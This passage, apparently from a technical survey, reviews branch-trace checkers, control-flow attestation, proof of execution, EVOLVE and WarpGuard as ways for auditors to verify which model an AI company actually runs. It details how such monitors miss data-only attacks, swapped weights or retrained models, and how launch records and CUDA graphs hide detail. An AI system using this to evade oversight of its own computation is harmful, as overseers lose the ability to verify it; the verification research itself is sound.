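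On average, DeepCheck wrongly flagged 0.15 per cent of benign chains and missed 0.60 per cent of malicious ones. The reported average accuracy of 98.9 per cent implies more errors than these two rates allow, so at least one of the three figures must be imprecise. In a further test, DeepCheck recognised all 64 real exploits. Four came from a public database, and the researchers generated the other 60 with standard tools and then altered them by hand.

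Even a false-alarm rate of 0.15 per cent could produce many false alarms, because a running program makes a great many jumps. If errors were spread evenly across the jumps a program executes, there would be 1,500 false alarms in every million checks. The real number could be much lower or higher, depending on how often the program runs the misjudged chains.

A more basic doubt is whether the network adds anything to a graph lookup. Its examples are labelled benign if the connection is in a graph and malicious if it is missing. GRIFFIN checks the same thing by looking up one bit, with no errors beyond those in the graph itself. A network could be more useful if it recognised legitimate connections missing from the graph, but the published tests do not isolate that case. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their random chains differ from real attacks and that a new version of a program may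 require retraining.

### Vendors' products and newer designs

Security companies have also taken up branch tracing. CrowdStrike introduced a feature in 2021 that uses Intel PT to look for exploits, and Prelude Security published a paper in 2025 on detection from processor traces. These vendors' accounts of their own work suggest that they expect the overhead of tracing to be acceptable on customers' machines, but the accounts are weaker evidence of what tracing catches than the published experiments are.

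Recent research has moved towards tracing less. Sachenbacher and colleagues (August 2026) consider continuous hardware monitoring unrealistic because of the computation and bandwidth it takes. They propose running ordinary software monitoring continuously and using a separate hardware monitor to examine a processor core in detail once the software finds something suspicious.

Their worked example is a login service that checks a password and then a second factor before it opens a session. An intruder gets in without the second factor and tampers with the software's log. The log shows a refused maintenance request, followed by a session with no matching login record. Based on this log, an attack tree, a diagram linking an anomaly to its possible causes, points to a configuration or logging fault. The hardware trace shows that the program made a forbidden jump and never checked the second factor.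 With this evidence, the same tree points to a serious intrusion.

The design also includes a buffer that briefly holds back the machine's output so that the monitor can block the output if it finds an anomaly. The buffer extends GRIFFIN's idea of holding back system calls, but uses equipment that the monitored machine cannot reach.

The proposal is preliminary. Its parts exist separately but do not yet work together, and the paper contains no measurements. Another weakness is that the software calls on the hardware monitor only when a log looks odd. The falsified log in the example looks odd enough, but if an intruder produced one that didn't, the software would not call on the monitor. Continuous tracing avoids this problem, as would checks at random times.

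### Attacks that stay on permitted paths

All of these detectors look for unusual jumps, so they have little to find when an intruder changes only the program's data. De Clercq and Verbauwhede call such attacks non-control data attacks and give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. The server ran its normal code for answering a request, making only jumps that the programmers had intended, but sent back more data than it should have.

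De Clercq and Verbauwhede report that later attacks of this kind could carry out arbitrary computation and get around CFI policies. Researchers had previously assumed that such attacks could only leak or corrupt data. A related family of attacks does redirect jumps, but only along edges the graph allows. Ge and colleagues note that these attacks have defeated every form of CFI that lacks a shadow stack, which is one reason they include one.

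Better decoding cannot recover the missing information, because the trace never contained it. Xia and colleagues recognised this in 2012 and asked for processors that record the address of each memory write. Intel's PTWRITE instruction has since met a small part of that need.

Defenders reply that a detector can be worth having even if it misses some attacks. Ge and colleagues write that CFI greatly reduces what an intruder can do with a given programming error, even though some attacks remain possible. Gu and colleagues add that diverting control flow was still the most common method of attack when they wrote. An intruder confined to permitted paths also has to find data that produces the desired effect, and not every program contains such data.

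This is a good reply for a server owner, who has other defences and mainly wants to make intrusion harder. It helps an auditor less, because a company can swap one model for another on its own machine without exploiting a programming error.

### What "low overhead" has been shown to mean

Published measurements of tracing overhead vary by a factor of more than 200. In the table, "SPEC" means SPEC CPU2006, a standard collection of programs that keep a processor busy.

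| Checker | Workload | Slowdown from recording alone | Slowdown with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIMon | Web, mail, file and caching servers | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| PT-CFI | 12 SPEC programs | Not given separately | 21% on average, up to 65% |
| PT-CFI | Nginx | Not given separately | Under 5% (latency) |
| GRIFFIN, strictest standard policy | SPEC | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| GRIFFIN, same policy | Web, mail and file servers | Not given separately | 2.7% |
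| GRIFFIN, same policy | Firefox | Not given separately | 13% |
| μCFI | Single-core processor with no idle core | Not given separately | Up to 652% |

The rows are not directly comparable. CFIMon ran on older hardware and wrote far more data per branch. The averages for GRIFFIN and PT-CFI cover different selections of SPEC programs with different inputs, so Ge and colleagues decline to compare them. PT-CFI's SPEC test also used the same inputs for training and measurement, so PT-CFI would seldom have needed its slow full decoding. Its overhead on unfamiliar inputs would probably be higher than 21 per cent.

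Overhead depends mostly on the type of work. A server produces no trace while it waits for a disk or network, so the checker can catch up. Overhead rises when the server waits less. CFIMon slowed Apache by less than 5 per cent when clients exchanged files larger than 2 megabytes with it. With 1-kilobyte files, which kept the processor much busier, throughput fell to 42 per cent of normal for uploads and 15 per cent for downloads. Recording caused 97 per cent of that loss, because Branch Trace Store writes so much to memory. Intel PT greatly reduces this recording overhead.

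With Intel PT, interpreting a trace takes more computation than recording it. In GRIFFIN's tests, recording alone slowed the monitored program by 4.7 per cent. Decoding raised the slowdown to 8.3 per cent, and comparing the jumps with the policy raised it to 9.5. These figures understate the work of interpretation because they measure only how much longer the program takes, and leave out the work of the six threads that decode its trace on other parts of the processor. With fewer threads, GRIFFIN slowed Nginx more, especially when it served small files.

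Canakci, Delshadtehrani and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Context-Sensitive CFI Enforcement through a Hardware Monitor*, tested μCFI with no idle core to run the checker. μCFI uses Intel PT and the program's earlier execution to check whether a jump is legitimate. Zhang and colleagues list its overhead as 10 per cent, but Canakci and colleagues found that it could reach 652 per cent when the program and the checker shared a single core. At that overhead, a one-minute job would take about seven and a half minutes.

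They then built a hardware monitor for a single-core RISC-V processor that delivers the trace in its original form, so it needs no decoding. Collecting the trace this way slowed programs by less than 1 per cent, but applying μCFI's checks to it slowed them by 43 per cent on average and by up to 277 per cent. Almost all of the slowdown therefore came from processing the trace, even without decoding. Comparing the 43 per cent average with the earlier 652 per cent does not give the exact amount by which the monitor reduces the slowdown, because 652 per cent is a worst case and was measured on a different processor.

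An experiment by Ge and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They constructed traces that a future processor might record, which included the source address of each indirect branch and left out the conditional branches. With these traces, GRIFFIN could enforce a fine policy without walking through the code. Processing performance improved by 90 per cent on average, and the traces shrank by 60 per cent. However, GRIFFIN could no longer rebuild the whole path, so it could not use a shadow stack.

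Zhang and colleagues claim that DeepCheck has zero overhead because it does not interrupt or modify the program. This leaves out the overhead of recording, which Ge and colleagues measured at 4.7 per cent, and the computation that the network needs. Chen and colleagues do not report an overhead for HeNet.

Complete checking has low overhead, roughly 3 to 6 per cent, on servers that often wait and have spare cores. Programs that keep a core busy more often slow down by around 10 to 20 per cent, and the checking also uses other cores. Ge and colleagues themselves say that performance like GRIFFIN's is generally considered insufficient for widespread adoption.

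None of these papers measures a machine that feeds GPUs. Such a host may spend much of its time waiting for the GPUs, as a file server waits for a disk. But in mainstream systems it also takes part in every step of generation, so even a short delay on the host could leave expensive GPUs idle. An operator might be able to tolerate the slowdown from recording a trace on the host but not from checking it there, and would then have to send the trace elsewhere for analysis.

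## From a local alarm to evidence for an outsider

A CFI checker can stop a program or warn the machine's owner, but it usually leaves no evidence that an outsider could examine afterwards, so a dishonest owner can say that no alarm went off. Researchers have developed two kinds of evidence for outsiders. Control-flow attestation provides a signed report of the path a program took. Proof of execution shows that a particular operation ran and that nothing else wrote its output. Most published schemes are for small embedded devices such as medical pumps and sensors, but EVOLVE, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, is for servers.

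### One request, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a server holds a large model A and a smaller, cheaper model B. A client asks for model A. Code called a router passes each request to one of the models, and the client receives an answer. The client, or an auditor, wants to know whether A produced it.

| Evidence | What the verifier learns | What could still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | The company's records name model A for this request | Anyone with access to the log could have written or changed the entry |
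| Load-time attestation | The server loaded the expected program and both models | The router sent the request to B, or something altered A's weights after loading |
| Control-flow attestation | The program went from the router to the code for A | The right code worked on the wrong data, such as B's weights |
| Proof of execution | The operation registered as A ran to completion after the request, and only that operation wrote the answer | The operation registered as A is not the model that the verifier has in mind |

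Burmester (2022) explains in *Retrofitting Remote Control-Flow Attestation for ARM TrustZone* that the strength of load-time attestation depends on when the machine computes its digests. A digest of the file at loading shows only that the machine started with the correct program. If the machine also hashes the program's read-only memory at each request, the verifier learns that the code has not changed since loading. Neither digest shows which parts of the code handled the request.

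Control-flow attestation fills that gap. If A and B have separate code, a detour to B appears in the report. But a report that covers only the execution path doesn't show which run produced the answer, so a server could run A to generate the report and return an answer from B. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, note that some schemes therefore add the program's inputs or outputs to the signed report. Proof of execution always ties the run to the answer.

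### Attesting a path step by step

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, introduced control-flow attestation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. **Reference.** Before any request, the verifier draws up the program's control-flow graph and computes a fingerprint for each permitted path.
2. **Challenge.** The verifier names the part of the program to run and sends a fresh random number.
3. **Trace collection.** The prover's machine runs the program, and a protected measurement engine adds each block to a running fingerprint.
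4. **Report.** The engine signs the final fingerprint together with the random number, using a key that only it holds.
5. **Check.** The verifier checks the signature and the random number, then looks for the fingerprint in its list.

The fingerprint is a chain of hashes. A cryptographic hash function H turns any input into a short value that, in practice, no other input shares. If Nᵢ is the i-th block that the program enters, the engine computes hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ), starting from h₀ = 0. For a refund of 250 in the refund program, the chain is:

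```
h1 = H(0,  lines 1-2)
h2 = H(h1, line 3)
h3 = H(h2, line 6)
h4 = H(h3, refer)
h5 = H(h4, line 7)
```

The verifier's list has two entries, this h5 and the corresponding value for a small refund. If an intruder swaps `refer` for `pay`, h4 and h5 both change, and the new h5 is not on the list. C-FLAT therefore catches an attack that a checker of single edges would miss. If the intruder instead lowers the amount to 20 before the comparison, the report contains the listed value for a small refund. The verifier can tell that the program paid without a referral, but can object only if it knows from another source that the amount was 250.

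Abera and colleagues built C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer with an Arm processor. They rewrote the program so that every branch first calls the measurement engine, which runs inside TrustZone, Arm's TEE. They tested it mainly on the control program of a syringe pump, which has about 13,000 instructions and 332 edges in its graph. C-FLAT detected all three attacks they wrote against the pump.

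One of those attacks changed only a variable, the dose. C-FLAT detected it because the program moves the syringe by repeating a loop, and the report includes the number of repetitions. A change to data can therefore affect a record of control flow when the data determines how often a loop runs. C-FLAT cannot detect attacks that change data without changing the path, and Abera and colleagues place them outside its scope, along with physical attacks on the device.

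Attestation added 1.2 seconds to the pump's delivery of a half-millilitre dose. That is 0.03 per cent of the running time, because the pump takes an hour to deliver that dose at a typical flow rate. The same delay would matter much more on a server that has to answer within seconds.

### A short hash or a full log

A hash has the same length however long the program runs, which suits a device with little memory. But the verifier has to know every acceptable hash in advance. Each independent two-way choice doubles the number of paths, so 40 in a row give about 1.1 trillion. Even a loop with only one such choice can follow 1,024 different routes in ten passes, and if the number of passes can vary, each possible number adds more.

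C-FLAT treats each loop as a separate small program. It hashes each distinct route through the loop once and reports how many passes followed that route. This keeps the verifier's list short, but the report grows with the number of routes (up to 1,527 bytes for the syringe pump) and does not record the order in which they were taken. This approach also doesn't help with choices outside loops. Abera and colleagues write that C-FLAT is not meant for arbitrary complex applications, and *ACFA* (2023), a paper on a later attestation scheme, calls the general problem of listing valid and invalid paths "often intractable".

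A hash that is missing from the list also tells the verifier very little. Caulfield and colleagues compare what a verifier can learn from three forms of evidence:

- A hash of the whole path shows at most that the path was invalid. The verifier cannot work out where the program went wrong.
- A full log contains every destination that the verifier cannot read from the code. The verifier walks through the code with the log, much as an Intel PT decoder does, and keeps its own shadow stack. It needs no list of paths, because it checks one step at a time, and it can identify the exact call or return that went astray.
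- A hybrid report logs calls and jumps but hashes the returns. The verifier can tell that some return was wrong but not which one, and after that point it cannot make sense of the logged jumps either.

They conclude that the full log is best for auditing, and they built a tool that uses such logs to find the instruction that corrupted the program and generate a repair. An auditor of an AI company has a similar reason to prefer a log, because an accusation based on one unexplained hash would be hard to defend.

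The log's drawback is its size. Designers manage this by recording direct branches as single bits, counting the passes of simple loops, and sending the log in slices. Intel PT also uses single bits, but *LO-FAT* (2017), which proposes custom circuitry that attests a path without slowing the program, argues that Intel PT cannot be used directly for attestation because it reports only the events that a reader cannot infer from the code. This is an obstacle for a device that must hash every step as it happens, since the device would have to decode the trace first. It matters much less if the verifier receives the whole trace and has the code.

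At least one attestation scheme has used Intel PT, and Joia Neto, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes know of no other. Their paper, *RAP-Track*, reports that the scheme's designers limited the analysis to one target function because tracing everything can produce very large logs. An AI server would face the same problem on a larger scale.

A report may also never arrive. Caulfield and colleagues use the term "run-time auditing" for schemes whose root of trust also ensures that the evidence reaches the verifier even when malware controls the rest of the device. A server's owner can still unplug the machine, so an auditor would have to count a missing report as a failed check.

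### Tracing hardware on Arm chips

Adding code at every branch is slow, so several groups have used Arm's tracing hardware, CoreSight, to record the path instead. *LAHEL* (Arias, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) combines CoreSight with TrustZone. While the program runs, a CoreSight component logs the branches taken and counts those not taken. LAHEL leaves the processor core unchanged but, according to Burmester, requires a specially designed chip around it. Burmester's own prototype uses only the CoreSight parts already on a low-end Arm board, and traces programs that run inside TrustZone.

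RAP-Track uses two tracing units found on some Arm microcontrollers. One unit writes the source and destination of each jump to a small buffer, and the other can turn that recording on and off depending on the address of the current instruction. Joia Neto and colleagues move every branch with an unpredictable outcome into one region of the program and record only while the processor is running code in that region. Without this step, the logs of their test programs would have been between 1.9 and 217 times as large as those of a leading scheme that adds code at branches.

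RAP-Track slowed the programs by 2 to 62 per cent, while the scheme with added code slowed them by 7 to 1,309 per cent. The chip's buffer holds only 4 kilobytes. When it fills, the program must pause while the device sends a partial report, but most of the test programs never filled it.

RAP-Track also allows only software on the protected side of TrustZone to configure the tracing units or access the log, so an intruder on the ordinary side cannot switch off the recording or edit its results. On a Linux server, however, the operating system controls Intel PT, and the audited company may run the operating system. Like Abera and colleagues, Joia Neto and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis.

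### A checker that learns from one run

A verifier that replays a log still needs a reference for what counts as correct, and the control-flow graph of a large program is never quite complete. *One for All and All for One* (Chilese, Mitev and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which earlier analysis tools missed 34.9 per cent of a program's blocks on average. A verifier relying on such a graph would reject honest runs that pass through the missing blocks. The paper's alternative, RAGE, learns from a single honest run and needs neither the graph nor the program's code.

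RAGE turns a run into a graph of the blocks that the program visited and the jumps between them. It labels each block with features such as how often and when the program visited it. A graph neural network, a model designed for graph data, then converts each block into a short list of numbers. To compare two runs, RAGE measures the distance from each block in one run to its nearest counterpart in the other, and takes the largest distance as its score. The threshold is the average score of about ten further honest runs, plus two standard deviations.

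The traces in the published tests came from DynamoRIO, a software tool that adds tracing code to a running program, and not from tracing hardware. RAGE separated all 40 real attacks from honest runs. These attacks came from an extended version of RIPE, the exploit collection that Ge and colleagues used to test GRIFFIN. Synthetic attacks were harder:

| Programs | F1 score, new jumps | F1 score, permitted jumps only | Honest runs wrongly flagged |
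|---|---|---|---|
| 18 embedded test programs | 98.0% | 91.0% | 3.2% |
| Five cryptographic programs | 97.5% | 84.4% | 5.5% |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The scores for attacks that use only permitted jumps are impressive, because a checker of single edges would miss all of these attacks. RAGE can detect them because they often repeat certain blocks unusually many times. However, the score for such attacks fell to 69.2 per cent on a program that exchanges encryption keys.

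At a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, an audit of a million honest requests would wrongly flag 32,000 of them. Some false alarms are unavoidable with a threshold of two standard deviations above the average. If the scores of honest runs followed a bell curve, about 2 per cent would exceed it. RAGE could therefore pick out runs for closer examination, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of wrongdoing.

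An AI company might welcome that RAGE's verifier does not need its code. But Chilese and colleagues assume the first run, which serves as the reference, is known to be honest, and in their design the prover records it. If a company had already swapped model A for model B when it recorded the reference, RAGE would treat B as normal.

### Linking an output to the operation that produced it

Proof of execution does not require the verifier to judge a path. Chantasantitam and colleagues define it by three facts that the prover has to demonstrate:

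- The requested operation is installed on the machine.
- The machine ran the operation when the verifier asked for it.
- Nothing except that most recent run changed the reported output.

To support the third claim, the root of trust must detect every attempt to write to the output. A branch trace cannot reveal every attempt, because a write instruction often takes its destination from data. A complete Intel PT trace could therefore help show that an operation ran, but could not by itself show that its output was untouched.

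*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) applies proof of execution to neural networks on microcontrollers. It lists the forgeries that a verifier must reject: results made up without running the program, and results from another device, another model, an incomplete run or different code. VECODI uses TrustZone to isolate the inference program, and it added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent, to an inference.

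However, Kiri and colleagues trust the company that provides the model. They reason that the provider can choose the model and so gains nothing by forging a result. This makes sense when the provider wants to protect its model on somebody else's device. But in an audit, the provider may have promised to run model A and have a financial reason to run model B.

### EVOLVE on a server processor

EVOLVE treats the model provider as the prover and a client or auditor as the verifier. It runs inside a confidential virtual machine, where the hardware blocks access from outside but does not isolate the programs inside from each other. EVOLVE adds code to make up for this. It does not use Intel PT or any other hardware branch trace.

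Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the program so that every indirect call and every memory write outside the stack (where functions keep their local variables) goes through a monitor. In the prototype, which uses Intel TDX, the monitor is part of the virtual firmware, the small program that starts the virtual machine. The TDX hardware measures this firmware when the machine starts, so the verifier can check that the expected monitor is in place.

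Each model has its own section of memory, and models can share library code. To make a request, the verifier sends its choice of model, the input and a fresh random number. The monitor authorises the chosen model's section, temporarily assigns the shared code to it, and starts the run. At each write, the monitor checks the destination and the address of the code that issued the write. If model B's code tries to write the output during a request for model A, the monitor detects it.

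Four flags record the result, and only the monitor can change them:

| Flag | Starts at | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 0 | Becomes 1 when the monitor starts the requested operation |
| Finish | 0 | Becomes 1 when the operation returns |
| Memory writes | 1 | Becomes 0 if the program tries to write to the input, the monitor or the flags, or if code from outside the operation tries to write to the output |
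| Indirect calls | 1 | Becomes 0 if a call goes to another operation, to shared code that is not assigned to the current one, or to a protected part of the firmware |

When the operation ends, the monitor puts the input, the output, the flags and the random number into a report. The TDX hardware authenticates the report, and a separate Intel enclave signs it for the verifier. The verifier accepts the answer only if all four flags are 1 and the measurements match the expected software. According to the paper's main text, the monitor blocks an unauthorised write to the output, but according to the appendix, it lets the write through. The flag drops to 0 in both versions.

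Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on model routing. They trained decision-tree models and small neural networks on five public datasets and put a small and a large version of each into one program, where the request determined which version ran. The tests measured time and did not include staged attacks. The case that EVOLVE would catch a diverted request rests on machine-checked proofs, which cover the monitor's basic checks but not the rest of the monitor.

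With EVOLVE, requests to the decision trees took 1.07 times as long on average as in the same virtual machine without it, and requests to the neural networks took 2.13 times as long. These figures include about 20 microseconds for generating the report, which takes the same time with and without EVOLVE. For most of the trees, this is longer than the few microseconds that the model needs. The model's execution alone took up to 2.78 times as long for the trees and up to 6.95 times as long for the networks.

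Each monitored write adds roughly half a microsecond, so the slowdown depends on how much arithmetic a model does between writes. The largest network has wide layers and does a lot of arithmetic per write, so it took only 1.31 times as long, or 1.9 milliseconds more. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe the end-to-end overhead as negligible, but that comparison includes about two and a half seconds to start the virtual machine. A server starts once and then answers many requests, so the per-request figures are more relevant.

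These models are all tiny by current standards and run entirely on the CPU. The largest network occupies 8.35 megabytes and the largest set of trees 29.17 megabytes. The result for wide layers suggests that bigger networks might slow down proportionally less, but nobody has tested EVOLVE on a large language model.

EVOLVE also needs the source code of the program and its libraries, because the compiler tool has to process all of it. The verifier then has to know the correct measurement of the rewritten program. An auditor who doesn't trust the provider would have to build the program independently or have someone they trust build it. Otherwise, the provider could register model B as model A and obtain a valid proof for it.

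The monitor may also leave the weights unprotected. Chantasantitam and colleagues mention tampering with them after loading as a threat, but the monitor's published rules protect only the input, the output, the flags and the monitor itself. The weights would be safe if the virtual machine kept them in read-only memory, but the paper does not establish that it does. The design also does not address physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use, and it depends on Intel's hardware and firmware being trustworthy.

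GPUs are the most serious obstacle for present-day AI. The monitor cannot detect memory writes on a GPU. The NVIDIA drivers that secure communication with the GPU also require an operating-system kernel, but EVOLVE's programs run directly on the firmware without one. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave both problems to future work. WarpGuard, by Lindenmeier and colleagues, extends control-flow attestation to GPU kernels, but only on an embedded board.

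## What a trace shows of a neural network run

An execution record is useful to an auditor only if it would differ when the company departs from what it declared. For a neural network, a host trace is a branch trace of the CPU program that prepares and directs the work. A GPU trace records the path through the code that does the arithmetic. A launch record lists in order the GPU kernels that the host started and the settings for each. How much these records reveal depends on how an AI program divides its work.

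### What passes through the host

Before an AI program can answer a request, the host reads the weights from storage and copies them to the GPU's memory. For each request, the host copies the input to the GPU, launches GPU kernels and reads back the result. A host trace covers the branches in the host code that does all of this. It can show that the program called the function that copies data to the GPU, but not which bytes the function copied.

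The trace may show how many arrays the weights are stored in. A weight file usually holds many separate arrays, and a program that loads them one at a time repeats a loop for each, so a reader who has the program could count the arrays from the trace. Two versions of a model whose weights are arranged the same way would produce the same count.

A host trace can also show part of how a GPU kernel was chosen and run. In programs written with CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for GPUs, each kernel commonly has its own small CPU function, called a stub, that launches it. A trace that passes through a stub shows which kernel the program selected, but not what code reached the GPU. Lindenmeier and colleagues explain that the host program handles GPU code as data, so no CPU branch leads into it, and that NVIDIA's launch software does not check that it is sending the intended code. Some programs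 instead pass the launch function a value that identifies the kernel, in which case the trace does not show which kernel was selected either.

Running a language model takes many kernel launches. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) examines one block of Qwen-2.5-7B, a fairly small model made of a stack of similar blocks. The block needs ten GPU kernels, and the CPU takes about 30 microseconds to launch each one. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, the computation in each kernel takes only about 10 microseconds, so the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the CPU.

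Operators reduce this waiting with CUDA graphs. The host goes through a sequence of launches once while the CUDA software records it, then replays the whole sequence with a single command. In the Qwen test, this shortened a generation step on the H100 from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds. *Foundry* (2026) describes CUDA graphs as the de facto way to speed up language-model inference.

Graphs also reduce the detail in the host trace. While the server answers requests, the trace shows only that the host replayed a graph. The individual kernel launches went through the host earlier, when the software recorded the graph, so an auditor would need the trace from that time to know what the graph contains. According to *CoRun* (2026), serving programs commonly use graphs to generate text but launch kernels separately to process the prompt.

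A launch record can list either graph replays or the kernels inside them, and the two lists differ greatly in length. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) counted 13,779 kernel launches and 405 runs of the main recurring graph for a model that generated one token at a time on a reasoning task.

Some newer compilers leave even less to record. *MPK* (2025) describes a compiler that turns a model's entire inference, even across several GPUs, into a single GPU kernel that stays running and schedules its own work. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026) has an AI agent build and tune such kernels. With such a kernel, a launch record might contain a single entry for work that now takes hundreds of launches, and a host trace would miss the scheduling inside the GPU.

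### The same code with different weights

Suppose a company runs exactly the code it declared but loads different weights. Much of a neural network's arithmetic multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs, which a simple program could do like this:

```
for each row r of the table
    total = 0
    for each column c
        total = total + weight[r][c] * input[c]
    output[r] = total
```

When both inputs are 1, a table of weights with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives the outputs 3 and 7. Changing the last weight from 4 to −4 changes the outputs to 3 and −1. In both runs, the outer loop repeats twice and the inner loop repeats twice for each row, because the number of repetitions depends on the size of the table and not on the numbers in it. Every branch therefore goes the same way, and a complete and authentic branch trace would be identical for both tables, whichever processor recorded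 it.

GPU code could in principle contain branches that depend on the weights. However, Lindenmeier and colleagues describe GPU branches that depend on run-time values as extremely rare, because programmers avoid them to keep code fast. They found none in the programs they tested.

Branch traces may not reveal a change in a model's weights, which is a serious gap for an audit. A company could train a tested model further, for example so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and then serve the new weights with the old code. The model would behave differently, but its GPU kernels and the branches inside them could stay the same.

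Weights can still affect the record indirectly, when the host acts on what the model produces. A language model normally generates text until it produces an end marker, so a model that writes longer answers needs more steps. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) studies models that fill in a text over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. Between passes, the host determines which positions are still open and compares values with a threshold, so its branches can depend on the model's results. For one request, the study counted 235 passes in the program and found the same number in a separate record of the operations that ran.

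A launch record can therefore measure how much work a model did, but the number of steps is a poor way to identify the model. The step count also depends on the prompt and usually on random choices during generation, and many models could take the same number of steps. To interpret the count, an auditor would have to run the declared weights on the same request, and could then compare the answers, which contain far more information.

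Evidence about the weights has to come from outside the trace, such as a check on the outputs or a digest of the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues warn that the weights could be replaced after loading, which a digest computed at loading would not detect.

### Other changes to a run

Other departures from a declared run are easier to detect. The entries below follow from what each record contains and are not experimental results. They assume that the record is complete and authentic and that the auditor has the declared code.

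| What changed | Host trace | Launch record | GPU trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Same, unless the outputs change the number of steps | Same, with the same exception | Usually the same, with the same exception |
| A model with a different structure | Often differs | Differs in kernels, settings or number of launches | Differs |
| A launch setting | Usually the same | Differs | May use only permitted jumps, but in a different number of threads |
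| Training instead of inference | Differs | Contains additional kernels | Differs |
| A GPU kernel compiled at run time | Shows the compiler running | Contains an unfamiliar kernel | Unreadable without the generated code |

Lindenmeier and colleagues imagine a robot that holds several approved models. An intruder makes it use one meant for a different task, and that model reports "no obstacle" on most inputs. The code of both models is genuine, so inspecting the GPU code alone doesn't reveal the swap. A launch record does reveal it if the record ties each GPU kernel to its call site (the place in the host program that launched it) and the verifier knows which kernels belong there.

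Checking kernel launches against rules works best when each model has its own kernels. Language models often share general-purpose matrix-multiplication kernels, and a software library may launch many of them from the same call site. A rule for that site would have to permit all of them, so the auditor would have to rely on the number, order and settings of the launches. With these, the auditor could probably tell a large model from a much smaller one, but not from a retrained copy of itself.

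The record can also change when the model does not. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and instructions. Compiling them for speed reduced the number of GPU kernels by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8, and could also change which kernels were used for matrix multiplication. *Beneath the Tokens* compared ordinary generation with multi-token prediction, which can produce several tokens per step. On the reasoning task, multi-token prediction reduced runs of the main graph per token by 56.4 per cent, but total kernel launches per token by only 2.1 per cent. An auditor's reference record would therefore apply only to a particular combination of model, compiler settings and generation method, and the auditor might need a new one every time the company tuned its servers.

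**Launch settings.** Each launch specifies how many threads to start and how to group them. Some GPU kernels use these settings to decide which data each thread handles. Lindenmeier and colleagues note that a changed setting can therefore alter the result without causing a forbidden jump. A host trace omits the settings because they are data.

An auditor could restrict the settings more tightly for generation than for prompt processing. *CoRun* explains that serving programs record graphs for a fixed set of sizes and pad smaller batches to fit, so a batch of 31 tokens might use the graph for 32. The list of permitted settings for generation would therefore be fairly short. Prompts vary much more in length, so they would need a looser rule.

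Inference only runs the model forwards, while training adds a backward pass that calculates how each weight contributed to the error. That pass and the weight updates need additional host code and GPU kernels, so a host trace or a launch record should show them. They may not appear in a record that lists only replays of a graph, which is a stored sequence of GPU operations. *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) describes recording the full forward and backward computation as a graph and replaying it with a single launch. An auditor would have to know what that graph contained to recognise the launch as training.

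Some forms of training are harder to recognise because the model first generates answers, which is inference, and then learns from them. If a company generated the answers on separate machines from those that update the weights, records from the generating machines would look like those of an ordinary service. An auditor would need records from the whole cluster, or evidence of where the answers went.

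**Run-time compilation.** AI frameworks such as PyTorch can generate GPU kernels while a program runs. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a graph prepared in advance cannot cover these kernels, and leave them to future work. A launch record would show that an unfamiliar kernel had run, but somebody would have to examine the code to tell an innocent new kernel from an unauthorised one.

Banning run-time compilation would sacrifice useful flexibility. *Hybrid JIT-CUDA Graph Optimization for Low-Latency Large Language Model Inference* (2026) notes that run-time compilation can handle data sizes and decisions that change during a run, while CUDA graphs need fixed data sizes and a fixed order of operations.

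### How WarpGuard follows both processors

Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, present WarpGuard as the first system to attest CPU and GPU execution together. They designed it to detect five kinds of deviation:

- The CPU program leaves its permitted paths.
- A GPU kernel leaves its permitted paths.
- Somebody alters a GPU kernel before it reaches the GPU.
- The host launches a genuine GPU kernel from the wrong call site.
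- The host launches the right GPU kernel with the wrong settings.

A GPU may run thousands of threads at once, too many to trace separately. NVIDIA's GPUs arrange threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally execute the same instruction together. WarpGuard therefore records one entry per warp. When a branch sends some threads one way and the rest another, the GPU runs each subgroup in turn, and WarpGuard records an entry for each. Each 16-byte entry identifies the block of code, the warp and the active threads.

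At each GPU kernel launch, WarpGuard's measuring software records the call site, a hash of the kernel's instructions, the thread settings and a counter that links the launch to its GPU entries. The verifier compares this information with a list of the kernels and settings permitted at that call site. It then checks the GPU entries against the kernel's control-flow graph. The hash does not cover the weights, so WarpGuard would accept different weights used with the declared kernels.

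The researchers staged one attack, in which a memory error diverted a GPU kernel into a function it should never call, and WarpGuard detected the jump. They argue from WarpGuard's design that it would also detect altered or swapped kernels and changed settings, but they did not test these cases.

The prototype also falls short of the design. It collects the CPU trace but does not check it. It has no prepared list of permitted launches, so it prints the launches it observed for a person to inspect. Someone must therefore still check manually for a swapped model, the case closest to what an auditor would ask about.

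In an audit, the company would control the software that WarpGuard trusts, including the operating system, drivers and CUDA. The GPU trace is also temporarily stored in memory that the monitored GPU kernel can reach, and Lindenmeier and colleagues accept that its protection is probabilistic rather than cryptographic. They exclude attacks that inject new GPU code or change only data inside the GPU.

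### What tracing a GPU in software costs

The tests ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board with 8 gigabytes of memory that the CPU and GPU share. WarpGuard recorded either every block of GPU code or only the entry to each function. The table gives running time as a multiple of the normal running time.

| Workload | Every GPU block | GPU function entries only |
|---|---|---|
| Eight image-processing models | 15.5 to 120 | 1.9 to 6.9 |
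| SPECaccel, a collection of GPU programs | 2.4 to 128 (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 (mean 26.7) |

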